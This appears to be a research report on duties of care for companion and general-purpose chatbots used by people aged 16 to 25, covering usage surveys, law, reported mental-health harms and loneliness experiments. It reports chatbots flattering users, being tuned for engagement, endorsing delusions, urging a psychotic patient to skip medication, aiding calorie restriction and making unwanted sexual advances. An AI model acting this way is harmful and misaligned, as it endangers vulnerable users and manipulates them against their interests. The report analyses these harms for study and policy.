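# Duties of Care for Companion and Social Chatbots Used by Young Adults

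## What are companion chatbots, and what is a duty of care?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company designs or markets to sustain a social, romantic or emotionally supportive relationship with its user. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. The same technology runs general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which some people also use for company. The companies that offer these products to the public (providers) now face lawsuits and new legislation over what happens to young people who come to rely on them, though most of that attention has gone to children.

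When a 17-year-old talks to a chatbot about a break-up, the provider may have to follow rules that legislators wrote for minors. Most of those rules stop applying when the user turns 18, even if the conversation is the same, and proposals for new law often keep the same cutoff. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. It asks Congress to impose a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, which would not cover 18-year-olds.

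This report covers people aged 16 to 25. Those aged 16 and 17 are late adolescents and, in most countries, legally minors. Those aged 18 to 25 are young adults, with nearly all the legal rights and obligations of people over 25. The upper limit comes from psychology rather than law. Jeffrey Arnett proposed in 2000 that the years from 18 to 25 form a distinct period of "emerging adulthood".

### Types of product

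Companion apps are the clearest case. Character.AI hosts a huge collection of characters, many of them written by other users, and one person may talk to dozens. Its owner entered bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Replika instead gives each user a single companion. The user chooses its name and appearance and may keep it for years.

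Social platforms also offer their own characters. Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters inside Instagram and Messenger, and Snapchat places its chatbot, My AI, among the user's chats with friends. Users can therefore find these characters in an inbox they already open many times a day, without looking for a companion app.

General-purpose chatbots probably account for most companionship use, at least among adults in the United States. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a survey from Elon University, found that among adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The survey first selected people who use language models "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot", so it may have missed people who use only companion apps. The 83% also counts any use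 of ChatGPT, including homework. But Pew Research Center, which did not select people in this way, found a similar imbalance. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used ChatGPT and 7% used Character.AI.

A regulation that defines companion chatbots by their design or marketing covers Replika but may miss the general-purpose chatbot that far more young adults have on their phones. Providers also blur the boundary between the two categories. In 2025, xAI added animated "companions", including a flirtatious one, to its general-purpose chatbot Grok.

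### What produces the sense of a relationship

A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations and computes each reply from the text it is given. The impression of a consistent character who knows the user comes from several additions to the model, which work best together.

The simplest is the persona prompt, a block of text that the software places before the conversation, often without the user ever seeing it. It might set out a name, a way of speaking, a life history and a relationship to the user ("you are her oldest friend"). The model then continues the conversation in a way that fits the description. Users of general-purpose chatbots can write such instructions too. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat and respond to them, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customised its personality.

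Stored memory gives continuity between conversations. The provider's software saves facts or summaries from earlier conversations, selects those that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model receives next time. If a student says on Monday that she dreads an exam, the chatbot may therefore ask about it on Friday, even though the model itself has not changed. Voice adds tone, pauses and laughter, and lets users talk while walking or lying in bed, when typing would be inconvenient.

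Some chatbots also send proactive messages, which start a conversation instead of replying to the user. A timer or an event in the account prompts the model to write a message, which arrives as a notification, like a text from a friend. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents on how Meta was training its chatbots to do this. The stated aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The question about her exam can reach the student before she opens the app.

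Training on user approval shapes a chatbot's messages. In the usual method, people compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its replies get higher predicted ratings. Since people tend to rate warmth and agreement well, this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Developers can also treat a user's continuing to talk as approval. In 2023, researchers at Chai, a companion app, described a system that generated several candidate replies and sent the one that a reward model scored highest for engagement. They reported that it lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

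None of this requires the software to feel anything, and many users know that. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users said the AI was not a friend, 31% said it was, and 15% chose "it's more complicated than that".

### How many young people use chatbots this way

Published figures vary widely, and few surveys use the ages 16 to 25. The broadest recent survey is by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which questioned people aged 15 to 22 online. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) summarises the results. US figures come from the Pew and Elon surveys and a smaller poll of all adults, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). In the Elon survey, 27% of adult internet users counted as companion users (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*).

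| Survey | Date | Sample | Age group in the figure | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Gault | Published November 2026 | About 16,000 people in 16 countries | 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 18–29 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 7% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | The same | 18–29 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 20% |
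| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | US adult internet users | 18–29 | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months | 36% |
| Verasight | May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | 18 and over | "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" | 35% |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from how the questions are worded. Pew provides the clearest evidence because it asked the same respondents about emotional support or advice and about companionship. Nearly three times as many young adults said they used chatbots for the first as for the second. Evidently, many people turn to chatbots for support or advice without thinking of it as companionship.

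Elon's 36% is high because its definition of companion use is broad. The seven uses include talking about feelings, asking for relationship advice and romantic chat, but also amusing or entertaining oneself, so a person who asks ChatGPT for limericks would count. Among companion users of all ages, 20% had turned to AI when lonely, 17% for role-play and 9% for romantic chat. The 36% for ages 18 to 29 is also slightly below the 38% for ages 30 to 49, which suggests that companion use, defined this broadly, is not particular to young adults. Pew asked more narrowly about emotional support and found that use does fall with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those aged 50 to 64.

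Verasight's result is harder to reconcile with the others. Verasight found that 35% of American adults had tried a companion app, yet Pew found only 3% using Character.AI, one of the best known. Part of the gap arises because Verasight asked whether people had ever used a companion app, and 10% of its respondents had done so just once. Some of the others may have been thinking of ChatGPT. Sampling error cannot explain the gap. The margin was 3.3 percentage points for Verasight and 1.6 for the whole Pew sample (Pew Research Center, 2026), though it is wider for any single age group. Elon's published margin of 3.68 points, given in the methodology for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), applies to the follow-up survey of 1,000 companion users, not to the 36%.

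Pew's figures are the safest to use for young adults in the United States. About one in five use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and about one in fourteen use them for what they would call companionship. Gallup's 33% may be higher partly because it covers younger people, including minors, and 15 other countries. Respondents in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI overall, with about 20% using it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

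Gallup's data suggest that most companion users have friends. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. Most users did not rate their relationships with AI very highly. A medium rating was the most common in most countries, although almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

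Two other surveys include people in the same age range. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a committed romantic partner. That figure excludes single people. In early 2026, a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland found that more than three in five AI users described AI as a "life adviser" or a "confidant", according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Because 11-year-olds and 25-year-olds have little in common as users, the pooled result is weak evidence about either group.

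Several of the most quoted numbers concern minors only and cannot substitute for data on young adults. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers in 2025 and found that over 70% had used AI companions and half used them regularly, as The Express Tribune reported in *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025). The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* covers nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. Roughly a third of the American and Brazilian teenagers frequently used chatbots to role-play, express thoughts and feelings or socialise for companionship, according to the lab's summary, *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*. A Pew survey of teenagers and their parents put teenagers' chatbot use of any kind at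 64%, while only 51% of parents believed their own teenager used one, as Courthouse News reported.

### Marketing to students and young adults

The largest campaigns aimed at students have promoted chatbots for study rather than friendship. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free access to ChatGPT Plus, its paid tier, through the end-of-year exams. In August 2025 Google offered students aged 18 and over in five countries a free year of its AI Pro plan, which includes the more capable versions of Gemini. Replika, by contrast, has long advertised companionship, with the slogan "The AI companion who cares".

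People do not always use a chatbot for its advertised purpose. Newsday, reporting on the Elon survey, noted that people also use assistants marketed mainly as productivity tools in their private lives. A student who signed up for help with statistics might turn to the same chatbot at two in the morning after a quarrel with her boyfriend. The provider may then be supplying her with a companion as well as a study aid.

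### Three senses of "duty of care"

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to another person. The term can mean a duty developed by courts, a duty set by statute, or an ethical duty, and people arguing about chatbots often switch between these senses without saying so. A climbing gym that rents out harnesses can illustrate all three.

Judges developed the court-made duty case by case, mainly through the law of negligence. Suppose that the buckle on a hired harness slips and a customer falls and breaks her ankle. To win a negligence claim she has to establish four elements:

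- **Duty.** The gym owed her reasonable care. This is easy to show, since courts have long held that businesses owe such care to customers on their premises.
- **Breach.** The gym did less than a reasonably careful gym would have done. Perhaps nobody had inspected the harness for a year.
- **Causation.** The breach led to the injury. If she never fastened the buckle, a new one would not have held her either, and the missed inspections made no difference. Courts also ask whether the harm was a foreseeable kind of result or too remote from the breach.
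- **Damage.** She suffered a loss that the law recognises. A broken ankle qualifies. A moment's fright usually does not.

If any of the four elements is missing, the claim fails. The elements are the same whether the customer is 17 or 20, although a court may expect more care from a gym that knows the customer is a child or a beginner.

A statutory duty comes from a legislature, which can decide in advance who owes what to whom. A statute might require climbing gyms to inspect every harness twice a year and keep a record. A gym that skipped an inspection would then break the law, and a regulator could act before anyone was hurt. The legislature can also limit the duty by age, such as by requiring a parent's signature for climbers under 18. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a statutory duty that would require chatbot companies to evaluate the safety of their products for minors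 and publish the results. It would also give injured users a clearer way to sue.

An ethical duty of care is what one party ought to do for another, given what it knows, how much power it has and how much the other relies on it. It can exist where no legal duty does. If a climbing instructor sees that a 20-year-old customer is too exhausted to climb safely, he ought to tell her, even if no court would hold the gym liable if he didn't. She may still choose to keep climbing, and it is also an ethical question how far her freedom to do so limits what the gym owes her. That question rarely arises in the same form with a child.

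## What mental-health harms have been reported among young users?

A negligence claim requires damage and causation, and what a provider ought to do depends partly on the harm it could have foreseen. Reports of harm concern suicidal crises, delusions and mania, emotional dependence, eating disorders, self-harm and sexual exploitation. Apart from lawsuits, these reports come mainly from five kinds of source, which measure very different things.

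| Source | Who counts | What they count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statistics | The provider | Users whose messages match its definition of distress | Distress that users don't type, and whatever happens after the chat |
| Clinical case reports | A patient's doctors | One patient, in detail | Patients whose doctors never publish |
| Health-record studies | Researchers who search clinical notes | Patients whose notes mention a chatbot | People outside care, and patients whom nobody asked |
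| Incident databases | Editors or software that scan the news | Events that reached the press | Private events, and often the medical history |
| Complaints to regulators | Users and their relatives | Grievances, mostly unverified | Anyone who doesn't think of complaining |

No public body collects reports of chatbot harms the way drug regulators collect reports of side effects. A 2025 Psychiatric Times article, based on a search for such reports, said there was no known systematic monitoring.

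### Suicidal crisis

The largest numbers come from OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

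| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

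The figures in the third column come from multiplication, for example 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million. Adding the rows would overstate the total because some users show more than one sign.

Reporting these estimates to two decimal places also makes them look more precise than they are. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. When real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the detector seldom makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and a detector catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates.

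OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million counts people who write to ChatGPT about ending their lives, whether the chatbot helps them, harms them or makes no difference. It would include someone who calms down and phones her sister, someone who grows more determined as the conversation goes on, and someone who has felt this way for months and feels no different afterwards. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed.

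Many people, especially young adults, have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. In the 2025 round of a yearly national survey by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), about 11% of 18- to 25-year-olds had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 4% had made a plan and 2% had attempted it (The Jed Foundation, *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*). Among all adults, the figures were 5.3%, 1.8% and 0.9% (SAMHSA, 2026). Any service with tens of millions of young adult users will therefore receive many messages about suicide, however safe it is.

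The survey covers a year and OpenAI's estimate covers a week, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. If 4% of young adults make a suicide plan in a year and each is planning for two weeks, then about 0.15% (4% × 2/52) are planning in an average week, which matches OpenAI's figure. The result would be 0.08% if each planned for one week and 0.31% if each planned for four. The match proves nothing, since OpenAI's users are of all ages and from many countries, and many people with a plan never mention it to a chatbot. Still, 0.15% is not obviously higher than one would expect if chatbots had no effect.

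According to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026), suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts all became less common among 18- to 25-year-olds between 2021 and 2025, but more common among adults aged 26 to 49 and those aged 50 or older. ChatGPT launched during this period, in November 2022. The decline among young adults is hard to reconcile with chatbots having a large harmful effect on the group as a whole. Chatbots could still have endangered a small number of them while other changes brought the total down. The survey also relies on self-reports and excludes people in institutions and those who have died.

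News reports have sometimes confused the figures further. OpenAI reported that its new model complied with its guidelines in 91% of cases on a test of conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News nonetheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

OpenAI also warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these. It had released its first report on teen use by October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). A report on teenagers leaves out most of the ages from 18 to 25. The company's staff also do not see everything its software flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

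### Delusions and mania

Journalists and some clinicians use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which symptoms of psychosis or mania appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, which can also include delusions. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis.

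In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that AI psychosis is caused by a combination of the user's existing vulnerabilities and the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. For example, if someone suspects that strangers are sending him messages, a friend would probably look worried, but a chatbot may agree and help him work out what the messages mean.

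*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the most informative case for this age group, a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety. He had come to believe that online media contained coded messages about a mission. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but he had improved little after six weeks. A peer-support worker then learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about the medicine, Noah repeatedly endorsed his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

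In this case, the patient was already psychotic when his chatbot use became heavy, so the chatbot did not start the illness. His doctors suspect that it interfered with his treatment. They switched him to monthly injections, explained how chatbots work and agreed a plan with him to limit his use. Over about three months, his delusions became less intense. Because his medication and chatbot use changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed. His doctors also note that he might have skipped doses even without the chatbot, because he did not think he was ill.

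A case that Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues reported in 2025 better fits the idea that a chatbot can trigger psychosis. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she was in contact with her dead brother. But she had been taking a prescribed stimulant and had slept very little, and either can contribute to psychosis.

Cases outside this age range have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports the treatment of a man in his thirties whose episode followed drug use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she also had a fever, was confused and had not slept at all, so her doctors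 had to investigate physical causes too.

Collections of cases can look larger than they are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) lists 35 numbered cases, but one is an expert commentary and another is a review of other research. An earlier collection of 17 cases came entirely from news articles, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). An expert told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that news articles may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts.

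Health records are better evidence because researchers can search them by a fixed rule instead of waiting for a striking case. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that 38 patients had possibly come to harm. The largest group was 11 patients with delusions. The notes on 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness.

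Half of the 38 patients were 28 or younger, but their ages were similar to those of everyone the service treated, whose median age was 27. On this evidence, possible harm was not unusually concentrated among the young.

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but this is not a rate of harm because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so most use probably went unrecorded. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the "tip of the iceberg" but accepts that part of the rise over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The study cannot show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and the researchers do not claim it proves that chatbots caused the harm.

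Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, is the setting of a second record study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026). It covers December 2022 to April 2026 and includes only patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. There were 73 of them:

- 28 had what the raters judged to be AI psychosis.
- 17 had used AI without apparent harm or benefit.
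- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not show that they had talked to one.

The last group is a reason to be careful with keyword searches, which can also find patients who fear ChatGPT but have never used it. Caldwell and Ho (2025) observe in *Machine madness* that delusions often borrow from whatever a society is preoccupied with.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other groups. The raters thought AI had mainly amplified an existing problem in 18 of the 28. Most of the cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The researchers treat the timing as a clue that the model may have contributed, but ChatGPT also gained many users in those years, and doctors became more likely to ask about it.

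The high share of first episodes matters for young adults because Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* gives 18 to 21 as the peak years for the onset of psychosis. The share may be high because chatbots are especially risky when the illness is beginning, or because people in a first episode are younger and therefore more likely to use chatbots. The illness can also lead to chatbot use, since a person becoming psychotic often withdraws from friends and stays up at night, when a chatbot may be the only company available.

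Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, which clinical notes rarely do. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, which supports the proposed mechanism. But the study cannot show how often chatbots lead to delusions, because the users in its sample were already delusional.

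Clinicians' accounts are consistent with this evidence. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times, most of them negative. One, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated. Some of those seven may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt records, so adding the two counts could count the same people twice.

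Incident databases can also distort the evidence. The OECD compiles its monitor of AI incidents from news reports. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the whole Danish study as a single incident. Its AI-generated summary mentions 54,000 patients but not the 38 who may have come to harm. An accompanying note states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse illness and even suicides, although the researchers had written the opposite about causation. The number of entries in such a database measures press coverage, and one entry may represent one person or dozens.

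Complaints to regulators come more directly from the people affected but are harder to check. In October 2025, WIRED reported on about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission had received since the product's launch. Many were about ordinary issues such as subscriptions, but several described delusions or paranoia in the complainant or a relative.

### Emotional dependence

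OpenAI looks for signs that a user has become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Its estimate of 0.15% of users is the only large-scale one of this kind, and it depends heavily on which cases the company counts. A student who talks to ChatGPT every night should not count if she still sees her friends. If she stops seeing them, she might count, but only if she mentions it in the chat.

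Doctors have no agreed definition of chatbot dependence either. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest treating it as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling. They present this as a viewpoint and a proposal for research. Dependence also builds slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when no single message looks unsafe. People with these problems may never see a psychiatrist, so hospital records are a poor way to find them. OpenAI's estimate also leaves out companion apps, where strong attachments are probably more common.

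### Eating disorders, self-harm and sexual exploitation

There is little evidence on eating disorders. Five of the 38 Danish patients had one, and the researchers mention chatbots that helped people count or restrict calories. Another six were in a category that combines suicidal behaviour with self-harm, so the study has no separate figure for self-harm without suicidal intent. SAMHSA's survey began asking about such self-harm in 2025, but only among people aged 12 to 17, of whom 11.2% reported it. The survey therefore has no comparison figure for chatbot users aged 18 or older.

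Sexual harm barely appears in the clinical literature, and most of what is known comes from complaints. Researchers at Drexel University examined 35,105 negative reviews of Replika on Google's app store and found about 800 that described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Some reviewers said they were minors. App reviews are anonymous and come from people annoyed enough to write them, so they can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

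Age also changes what counts as harm. Sexual role-play with a 17-year-old is a failure of protection whether or not the user asked for it. A 19-year-old may have wanted it, so a researcher has to find out whether it was unwelcome, or whether the app used it to sell a subscription. A single count for ages 16 to 25 would combine these different cases.

### What would show a higher risk at 18 to 25

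None of these figures gives the rate of chatbot-related harm among users aged 18 to 25. OpenAI's 2025 estimates are not broken down by age. The Danish study gives the median age of its patients, but its data cannot show how many people of each age used chatbots. SAMHSA has good rates by age, but they do not separate chatbot users from everyone else.

Case counts alone would be misleading, because young adults use chatbots for mental health more than younger people do. About one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 use them this way, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Use is most common at ages 18 to 21, when the share is 22%, according to Michigan Medicine. If an older group of the same size had half as many such users, and each user faced the same risk, clinicians would still see twice as many cases among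 the young.

To find the excess risk, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Suppose that in one year 60 of every 100,000 heavy users aged 18 to 25 had a first episode of psychosis, against 40 of every 100,000 comparable non-users. The users' risk would be 1.5 times as high, an excess of 20 cases per 100,000. If the figures for people in their forties were 15 and 10, the users' risk would also be 1.5 times as high, but the excess would be only 5 per 100,000. Chatbots could therefore raise the risk by the same proportion in both age groups and still cause four times as many extra cases per 100,000 users in the younger one, because psychosis more often begins at that age.

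Making the groups comparable is hard. People who are lonely, sleep badly or have early symptoms may use chatbots more, so researchers would have to measure loneliness, sleep and symptoms before the heavy use began. They would also have to ask every patient about chatbots in the same way.

Chatbot providers have users' conversations and some information about their age, while hospitals have the diagnoses. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and scientists at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use. Because everyone in the study will be a patient, it could not show how much chatbots raise the risk of needing treatment. To measure that risk, researchers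 would need to follow a large group of young adults, most of them well at the start, alongside a group of older adults.

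## What do experiments show about chatbots, loneliness and dependence?

No experiment so far can show how often a chatbot contributes to psychosis or a suicide attempt, because such events are too rare to measure in a trial of a few thousand people. Researchers have studied more common outcomes, such as loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence, over periods from 15 minutes to six weeks. These trials assign chatbots at random, so if one group ends up lonelier than another, it is unlikely to be because lonelier people chose that chatbot. In most of the trials, though, the average participant was about 40.

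### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial. Its 981 participants, whose average age was 40, were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly varied the form of the chatbot and the topic of conversation. Participants either typed to the chatbot or spoke with a version that had a neutral or more expressive voice. They talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which here meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when away from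 it.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between the groups. Among people with the same amount of daily use, those who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the form of the chatbot also affected how much people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice, so comparing only people with equal use undoes some of the randomisation. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports in its abstract no significant effects of either the form or the topic, so citing the trial as evidence that voice protects users means relying on the earlier analysis.

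The trial could not test whether using a chatbot affects loneliness, because every participant used one. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

### Why heavy users fare worse

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. People who used ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This result remains in the revised abstract, but it is a correlation, because participants were not randomly assigned different amounts of use.

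Heavy chatbot use could make people lonelier, or loneliness could lead them to use chatbots more. Suppose a participant's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier and, with his evenings now empty, spends longer talking to ChatGPT. His data would show heavy use and loneliness, although the chatbot had not made him lonely. Another participant might enjoy her evening chats so much that she stops phoning her friends and becomes lonelier as a result, and her data could look the same as his.

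Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* that lonely people probably used the chatbot more to begin with, and that the analysis cannot rule this out because it models final scores rather than changes. They are only partly right, because the analysis adjusts for initial loneliness and so in effect compares people who started out about equally lonely. Unless the questionnaire measured loneliness badly, initial loneliness should not produce the correlation by itself. But the adjustment can't account for events during the study, such as a break-up in week two, that could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The dependence scores are also harder to interpret because participants first answered those questions after a week of use, when some might already have become attached.

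Ophir and colleagues also point out that the effects were very small and that five minutes a day is little exposure. They add that a lack of clear evidence of harm does not show that chatbots are safe. OpenAI describes the links between extended use and worse outcomes as correlations.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants. Participants were randomly assigned to stop for either two weeks or one day, and software blocked more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to a point where about 46% were less lonely. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial,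 the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 participants answered that survey.

Using AI probably made these people slightly lonelier, but not mainly by giving them an artificial friend. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Without it, some took their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead. Stopping did not help the heaviest daily users more than the others, although we would expect it to if each extra minute did harm. It did help people with older accounts. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable.

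Two other studies had similar findings. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The companionship came first, but something else, such as depression, could still cause both the companionship and the lower wellbeing.

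### Relief after a conversation

The strongest evidence of benefits comes from measurements taken immediately after people talk to a chatbot. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had participants spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after talking to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after talking to a person. The fall after YouTube was smaller and not statistically significant, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

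These groups were small, with 54 chatbot users and 46 people who had talked to a human. The researchers had recruited 601 people but excluded about half for failing a question about the survey. The results held when the researchers included them. With so few participants, however, similar falls in loneliness don't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a person does.

In a longer study, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. The average age was 40. Loneliness was about 6 points lower after each conversation than before it. But loneliness also fell from day to day in the control group, and the gap between the groups did not grow over the week, so there was no sign that the relief from each conversation accumulated. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%),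 but the results were similar when the researchers included them.

In a third experiment, which shows more clearly what relieves loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to sums, unit conversions and grammar did not reduce it. People also felt far more "heard" by the companion. Because the model was the same, the caring manner must account for most of the difference.

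### Trials with students

Early research on students could not separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons for using one. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) recounts that about 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. In the survey, 3% credited Replika with halting suicidal thoughts. Those reports matter, but lonely students may have been more likely to choose Replika, and people it had disappointed may already have stopped using it.

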